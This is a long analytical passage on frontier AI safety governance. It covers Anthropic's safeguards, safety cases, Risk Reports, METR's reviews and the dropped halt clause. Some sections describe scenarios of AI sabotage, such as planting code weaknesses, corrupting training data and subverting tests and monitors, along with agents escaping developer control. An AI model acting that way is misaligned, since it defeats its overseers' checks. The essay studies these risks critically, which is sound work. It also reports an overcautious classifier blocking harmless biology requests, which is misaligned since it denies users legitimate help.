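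Ho and Berg point out that a company that finds a dangerous capability has to accept additional safeguards, so it may test too little or report too favourably. Companies may also have a smaller incentive to overstate a model's abilities, because a warning about them is also an advertisement. Ho and Berg would put more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, though such bodies do not always get access before a release. Painter wanted independent experts to check how companies interpret their own results, and warned that detailed reports achieve little if nobody reads them critically.

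Adopting safeguards as a precaution reduces a company's incentive to ignore signs of danger, because it does not have to announce that its product could help a terrorist. It can also leave unresolved indefinitely whether the product could do so. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it said it was still investigating whether the model needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them if it did not.

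### Did either commitment delay a release?

There is no public evidence that either company postponed its launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, and OpenAI activated its safeguards when it launched ChatGPT Agent. Earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing its safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo that "we really don't want to impact customers". A short internal delay is possible, but neither company reported one.

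The commitments very probably changed what the companies released. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 that included real-time classifiers, later checks for jailbreaks, and a requirement that more than one person approve access to weights. All of these appeared in May 2025. Anthropic might have built some of them anyway, but the close match is hard to explain unless the policy guided the work. Painter reports a similar effect elsewhere, where executives hire more people to work on safeguards once they see that unfinished ones could delay a new model.

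If preparation works this well, a company can keep its promise without ever having to stop. But Anthropic had also given itself ways to avoid a delay if preparation failed. Its May 2025 policy allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as switching to a weaker model for one subject, and Anthropic expected to rarely need to withdraw a model.

Customers have noticed the safeguards more than any delay. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its restrictions on AI research provoked a backlash. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). The model's biology classifier also caught many harmless requests and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic later retrained the classifier to let more of these through, as described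 in its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

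## Safety cases, from proposal to company risk reports

Anthropic and OpenAI activated their biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not show that their models lacked a dangerous ability. A safety case, the structured argument that the scientists wanted governments to demand, extends this burden of proof to whether a system is safe enough overall. Anthropic has since published several documents that come close to safety cases, and outside reviewers have found significant gaps in the reasoning.

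### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top claim, that the system is safe enough. It may include a number, such as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope states which model, users and safeguards the claim covers, for how long, and on what assumptions. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those smaller claims with test results, expert judgements or records.

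A reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports each sub-claim and whether the top claim follows from the sub-claims. Specialists call a reason to doubt either one a "defeater". The safety case has to explain why the test results mean that the model is safe, not just record good practice, because a company could run every recommended test and still have a dangerous model.

### A small example

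Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Its top claim might be that, over the next year, the model will bring people with only basic training in biology little closer to making a weapon than a search engine would. The claim covers the company's own online service and assumes, among other things, that nobody steals the weights. The argument could have four sub-claims.

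| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which steps a novice would need help with | Interviews with biosecurity specialists | A specialist points out a route that the company missed |
| The model cannot give enough help with those steps | Written tests, expert questioning and a trial with novices | Novices do well on a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, despite its poor test scores |
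| The testers drew out the model's best performance | Records of tests with refusals removed and tools added | An outside team gets a much higher score with a better method |
| Improvements during the year will not change the result | Forecasts and a safety margin | A new tool or further training takes the model past the margin |

Even if all four are true, the top claim could be false. The tests cover the model alone, but a novice might combine it with another company's model and complete steps that neither could explain by itself. If someone steals the weights, the assumption fails, and people can no longer use the safety case to judge how dangerous the model is.

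Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each sub-claim, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent. The chance of catastrophe is lower than the remaining 19 percent, since few people try to make such weapons and most of them would probably fail. But to meet an objective of one in ten million per year, the developer would have to show that, even if the argument was wrong, the chance of a catastrophe was only about one in two million. Nobody has evidence that precise about AI, so early safety cases tend to describe risk with words such as "low".

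### Where the method came from

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York (2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow the rules without thoroughly examining the safety of its own system. Safety cases made the company responsible for that examination.

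The method then spread to other industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore installations under regulations dating from 1992, and its Ministry of Defence requires them for all equipment it acquires. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram the argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of security because good ones are hard to write or review.

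Bengio and colleagues cited aviation, medical devices and defence software as precedents. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof partly because tests can easily miss a dangerous ability, so finding no danger in a test should not count as proof of safety. They also doubted that governments could quickly build enough expertise to find every problem, while developers already knew their own systems well. They thought safety cases were politically realistic because people who expect AI to remain fairly weak can accept the requirement, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

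Under the scientists' proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and auditors to assess each safety case, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false.

### How the idea reached the companies

Several papers adapted the method to AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and his co-authors distinguished four arguments a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that other, trusted AI systems have vouched for it. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, as the example above does, and thought companies could already write reasonable ones. They thought using the other arguments for more capable models would require research breakthroughs.

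The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year. Its staff wrote templates that developers could adapt, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Google DeepMind included safety cases in its framework as part of its response to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew on safety case methods when it revised its policy in October 2024. The revised policy required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below its thresholds. Anthropic also promised a separate affirmative case for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. GovAI notes that this second case would explain how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

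Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of many careful engineering decisions, not merely because it did not crash during testing. A safety case about biological weapons should therefore also cover the developer's earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data. They also criticise the cyberattack template for supporting one of its claims directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

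### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the kind of argument its policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), covers the risk that a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research. It concludes that the risk from the company's deployed models as of that summer was very low, but not completely negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the claim covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a stated scope.

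Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but showed them to METR and to an internal team that tested the argument. It asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This is useful because readers who cannot see a passage can at least learn whether a reviewer thought it should be public.

Anthropic later promised such reports for future models because it expected those models to come close to its threshold for automated research, according to a statement quoted by NDTV (2026). Its first regular Risk Report, in February 2026, also included a version of the argument from its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

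Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the sabotage argument on four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains its models, make dangerous hidden goals unlikely.
- Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no consistent dangerous goals.
- The model is not capable enough to deceive those tests.
- It has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, or to carry out long and complicated plans.

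The company then describes its monitoring and security and goes through eight ways sabotage could happen, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting a later model's training data.

The claim that the model cannot deceive the tests looks like the weakest step. If it is false, the reassuring test results count for much less. The claim also becomes harder to support as models improve, and Anthropic acknowledges that more capable models may be better at subverting its tests and monitoring. METR reviewed the separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

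### The February 2026 Risk Report

The Risk Report also covers automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological threat. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible. For new weapons that could be far more destructive, it rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic could no longer argue that its best model could not help with known weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent on one of the long virology tasks, well above the 80 percent threshold. Anthropic argued instead that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model. It did not repeat the planning trial or the expert questioning with Claude Opus 4.6, and reported the results for Claude Opus 4.

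For automated research, Anthropic did make an inability argument. Its main claim was that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Its evidence was mixed:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | The model solved about 21 on average |
| First set of internal research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second set of internal research tasks | 0.613, above the 0.6 line for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
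| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | Fairly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

A score above 0.6 meant that this test could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, though it did not prove that it could. The first set of tasks had also become too easy to measure further progress. The conclusion therefore depended mainly on the survey, which asked whether better tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

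### What METR concluded

METR examined this part of the Risk Report between March and May 2026, with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the section's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

The survey had several faults. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic would have recorded the same unanimous result, even though 40 percent is not very low. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged reassuring answers.

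Five of the 16 had first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and said that these respondents had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations and pointed out that Anthropic had followed up on only the more worrying answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

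Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the reasoning. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. It described how progress might speed up dramatically without full automation if AI systems took over the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. In August, Anthropic reported a mild version of this speedup. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said its research was significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast.

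METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without that evidence. A safety case should be convincing before the decision it supports, but some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so the case became convincing only after the release.

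Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

### How a Risk Report differs from a system card

An ordinary system card mainly records tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's capabilities and its results on safety tests, including tests of its safeguards. A Risk Report uses such results in an argument about whether the company's activities are acceptable. It is therefore much closer to a safety case than a system card is, but it still differs from the safety cases the scientists described.

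| | System card | Anthropic's Risk Report | The scientists' safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model, or a few related ones | The company's total risk, including some models it uses only internally | A frontier system and the developer's plans for it |
| Timing | With a model's release | Every three to six months | Before high-risk steps |
| Main content | Test results | Ratings of each risk, with reasons | Falsifiable claims that the system will not cross red lines |
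| Who decides whether it is good enough | The company | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Governments, with help from experts and auditors |

The Risk Report's wider scope is an advantage, because a dangerous model may do harm before its release. GovAI found in early 2026 that no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But because the report is published on a schedule, it may appear after customers have started using a model, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. It also has no agreed limit on risk. "Very low" might mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so a critic who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand cannot tell whether Anthropic disagrees.

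### From an affirmative case to a strong argument

Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer commits the company to an affirmative case for automated research. Instead, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold. For automated research, the developer should show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself, and that its users, anyone who steals it and the developer's chief executive could not easily use it to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations on its own. But it promises to require a strong argument if it has a clear lead in developing such a model, and to match its competitors' protections if they can all make a strong argument.

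The recommendation is quite demanding, arguably more so than the old promise, but the old promise applied to Anthropic whatever its rivals did. For now, Anthropic judges whether its own arguments are adequate. It would like third parties to oversee all the leading developers and make that judgment, which is close to what the scientists requested in 2024.

In return, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports regularly. Each report must describe the dangers, evidence and safeguards, rate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The company must also publish an update when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant additional risks. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, in April, between two Risk Reports.

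Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the report's conclusion. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. If they do, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish anything except confidential information. These rules are good but will not apply often. By August the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also request a review, though it had not requested one of that month's Risk Report. The commentator thezvi (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust should at least request one next time.

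### Can developers grade their own work?

GovAI worries that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic answers that few organisations are ready to do comprehensive reviews, and that it is working towards making them routine. METR's review is the best evidence that outsiders can already do useful work. METR found a counting error and a gap in the argument after Anthropic's internal review.

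Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the August Risk Report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the report misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to a redaction. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This may be a cheap way to find mistakes, but a review by the company's own model is hardly independent, especially when the subject is whether its models can be trusted.

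Outsiders can also write the assessment themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, an outside evaluator, still needed the companies' cooperation. Later agreements to place evaluators inside companies may make such assessments easier.

### What if nobody thinks of the danger?

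A safety case covers only the dangers its authors consider. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

Anthropic's February Risk Report relied on classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but it left out a serious problem that already existed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the company's models, and the report's argument did not cover these platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the failure.

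The Next Web reports that Anthropic later used an AI model to search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real risk, but said the discovery made it seem more likely that other, similar problems existed. In August it raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

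Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument made the error easier to identify and correct. Anthropic could say exactly what its earlier reasoning had missed, and other developers can now check for the same mistake. Feakins and colleagues would also keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions still needed to deal with them. Such a log would have helped only if someone had thought to include the contractors' platforms. An outsider who mapped every route to the model would have had a better chance of finding those platforms than one who only checked the published argument.

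### Arguments written to fit a decision

A company that wants to release a model may start with the conclusion that the model is safe and look for reasons to support it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that safety cases for AI are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development, though they share his concern about documents written at the end.

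Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. In August it changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new definition. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, but the new threshold also makes it easier for the model to pass.

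On misalignment, by contrast, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. The company could have kept the old rating if it had only wanted a favourable document.

Buhl and colleagues recommend that different people write, review and challenge a safety case. This would catch some weak arguments, but it would not stop a company from changing its definition of "safe enough". The scientists proposed that governments set the limit, so that a developer revising its argument could not also change the standard it had to meet.

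## The pause scientists wanted and the halt clause Anthropic dropped

Anthropic never promised the kind of pause that scientists asked for in 2023. Its responsible scaling policy did include a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. When Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, critics said the company had dropped its commitment to pause.

An unconditional pause begins whatever a company's tests show. It may last for a fixed time, like the six months in the pause letter, or until certain conditions are met, as in the Statement on Superintelligence. A halt clause takes effect only if a model crosses a threshold and the required safeguards are missing. If a company's newest model shows no sign of danger, only an unconditional pause would stop its work. If the tests are inconclusive, a halt clause lets the company continue until somebody makes a good case for stopping,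 whereas a company that has already paused needs a good case to resume.

### How the companies answered

No leading developer agreed to the 2023 pause. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an MIT event that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He agreed that more caution was necessary, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

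In May 2023, less than two months after the letter, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. In December it reported that the largest version had beaten GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it used. If those results are a fair guide, Google spent part of the proposed pause training the kind of system the letter was about. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

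Pichai did have a point about governments, but none of them imposed the moratorium that the letter had requested as a fallback.

The companies responded even less to the Statement on Superintelligence. About two weeks after its release, OpenAI accepted in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. That condition would restrict deployment, whereas the signatories wanted to prohibit development. On the same day, Microsoft announced a team to work on what it called "humanist superintelligence".

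A year later, Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, which is a kind of halt clause, but one triggered by the company's leaders changing their minds.

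### A better pause, or a substitute for one?

About a month after Anthropic published its policy, several people who took the dangers seriously began to argue about its value. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft it, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, and should campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought companies and governments would find this easier to accept than an immediate pause, because they would be risking future profits rather than giving up something they already had. He sympathised with people who wanted to stop altogether, but did not think it was realistic yet.

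Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on the idea of RSPs, were more cautious. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a pause that only some developers observed. He thought RSPs were a good compromise between people with different views of the risk, but worried that companies would use them to argue against regulation. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

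In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that an enforced global pause, including limits on making computing hardware, would reduce the risk much further. He thought a pause in the West alone might not help much, because chips would continue to improve and accumulate, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules. Christiano supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations otherwise.

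Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, disagreed in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established industries, companies decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. Anthropic had not named such a level, so it was hard to tell whether its thresholds were in the right place. Campos also thought the name "responsible scaling" assumed what the companies still had to prove. He suggested calling the policies voluntary safety commitments.

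Hubinger was right that a pause needs a condition for ending it. But his proposal worked only if companies kept their conditions once these became hard to keep. A pause in 2023 would have had an immediate effect, whereas a company that promises to pause later can change the promise before it has to pause.

### Anthropic's clause, version by version

A developer could use the escape clause in METR's 2023 template only after exhausting other ways of preventing the risk from its rivals, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and work with governments to limit scaling by every developer, including itself.

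Anthropic's original exception was narrower than this, but the company broadened it in 2024.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model nears the next safety level and the safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
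| 3.0, February 2026 | Only in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing | None needed |

The exception in version 2.0 was in a footnote. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. GovAI points out that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many people understood the promise to pause as binding. Anthropic did not correct them, and it described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

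Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and, as quoted by GovAI, calls its move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change. Some critics reply that Anthropic's commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests. The earlier text partly supports both sides because it contained an explicit promise to pause and an explicit exception.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic was supposed to meet a high standard but could lower it if its rivals did not meet it too. Version 3.0 instead starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise only if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights from theft by states went from a requirement for more capable models to a recommendation for the whole industry.

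### What the other large developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also written halt clauses, and each has left itself some way to avoid stopping alone. The table describes their frameworks as of early 2025.

| Company | When it would halt | What could excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the "Critical" level, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | A rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
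| Google DeepMind | If available safeguards may not be enough, its response "may" include putting deployment or development on hold | Whether it follows the framework may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta | It stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk | No separate clause, but a model may not count as unique if a rival's model has the same ability |

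OpenAI's escape clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. If two competing companies both had this clause, neither could use it to make its safeguards weaker than the other's, but a third company with much weaker safeguards could still lead both to relax theirs.

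Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. In 2024 the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take extra steps to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level without the right protections. In 2025 it made a pause just one possible response. Meta's wording has a different weakness. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's and say its own is not unique.

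All three companies have since revised their frameworks or announced plans to do so. The Future of Life Institute criticised four developers for weakening or dropping their promises to pause. Of the four, Anthropic had been the most open about doing so.

### Does the risk depend on everyone?

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 begins with a collective action problem, in which companies would be better off acting together but each loses by acting alone. Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so if one company stops while the others continue with weak protections, the world may become less safe.

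This argument is most convincing for misuse. A terrorist who cannot get help from Claude can try another company's model, so one company's caution has limited effect. The argument is less convincing for the danger that a company loses control of its own model, because each developer adds a separate risk. If four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the chance that at least one does is about 19 percent. If one developer stops, that chance falls to about 14 percent.

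Stopping would make things worse only if it made the other three more dangerous. In this example, the risk from each would have to rise from 5 percent to more than 6.6 percent. If the company that stopped had been unusually careful, with a risk of only 2 percent, a rise to about 5.6 percent would be enough. So Anthropic has to show both that its rivals would keep going and that its absence would make them more dangerous.

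GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it was tested. One advantage is that the company made the change openly and well before it expected to face the choice. By contrast, in May 2025 it narrowed a security standard eight days before applying it.

### Would a pause hand the lead to someone worse?

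Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), illustrates this with rough numbers. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 percent when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

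Those numbers are based on the assumptions that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and that its presence does not make the race more dangerous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts both. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, it encourages other companies to copy the racing as well as the example. He also calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

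Amodei partly agrees. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he says that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence if it slowed down and fell somewhat behind, but might lose it all by stopping for years.

The disagreement depends largely on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good to anyone who thinks care and competent work can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim, whoever leads, to anyone who thinks it is much harder. If the chances of success were 30 percent with Anthropic in front and 28 percent without it, for instance, the company would give up only two percentage points by stopping, and the warning this sent might be worth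 more than that.

GovAI similarly argues that a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might push governments to solve the collective action problem. The company could instead publish a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable but justified continuing. GovAI does not expect that to get the same reaction.

### Do costly triggers discourage honesty?

The other argument for version 3.0 is that if a company must pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. GovAI reports this as one of Anthropic's justifications. Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, which suggests that the concern is at least plausible, although the policy would not have required a long pause in that case.

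In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic puts more weight on a related problem, which it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models scored well on quick biology tests, but those scores did not establish how dangerous the models were. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Because it was uncertain about the danger, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

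These are real problems, but a company could deal with them without dropping the promise. An outside body could decide when a model had crossed the threshold, which would weaken the company's incentive to judge its own tests generously. A company could also promise to stop whenever it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic had applied its biological safeguards on that basis. This would probably cause more false alarms, and Anthropic might reasonably refuse to accept them if other companies did not. The incentive argument is at least as strong against letting developers judge their own models as it is against pauses.

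Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that Security Level 5, which means security against top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". But according to GovAI, the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to RAND's Level 4. Reaching Level 4 may still have been very expensive, but RAND's judgment about Level 5 does not show that it was impossible.

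Anthropic could have made compliance easier by writing weak definitions for its higher safety levels. It said it rejected this option because weak definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Quietly weakening the promise in this way would have misled readers more than version 3.0 does.

### The verdicts on version 3.0

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow, and they valued the new reports and public goals. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw the loss of the halt clause as smaller than other critics did.

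They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy and might now weaken their promises without adding new reporting. Anthropic could also have offered more in exchange, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability.

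They argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. METR's template had also made intensive campaigning a condition for continuing. Anthropic has since pushed harder. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposes legislation that includes limits on the pace of development. But Mowshowitz thought a bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

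The harshest public criticism came from *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement does not mention the pause, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of, among other things, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and promoting self-improving AI to investors while warning the public about it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

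They include David Krueger, who co-wrote the scientists' 2023 request for if-then commitments, and Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are not among the names listed on the statement's website.

Version 3.0 can fairly be said to have "weakened" the policy, but not "quietly." Anthropic announced the change in a long post, explained which parts of its original plan had failed, and published the old and new texts. "Quietly" better describes some of the smaller revisions.

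### What still binds Anthropic

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic still promises to require a strong argument for safety when it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' protections when they can all make such an argument. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed to keep either promise, but only for models that meet the threshold for automated research. The first promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

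Neither promise applies to a close race in which one company is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are two months apart, and one competitor has poor security. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, because it has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this situation, in which a halt clause would matter most, may well be the usual one.

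The trigger has become narrower too. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the threshold if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing, for example because other sources of progress were shrinking. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, which steady progress would not show. But under this definition, a company could depend on AI for most of its research without triggering either promise.

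Some of Anthropic's promises, including the one to keep its ASL-3 protections, do not depend on what its rivals do. If the argument that other companies already create risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements keep part of METR's idea that a company should openly account for its decision to continue, but Anthropic does not have to declare that its work is unsafe.

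Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Missing one would be embarrassing but would not stop a model. The company has met some goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule.

The board can change any of these promises after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

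### A pause without a promise

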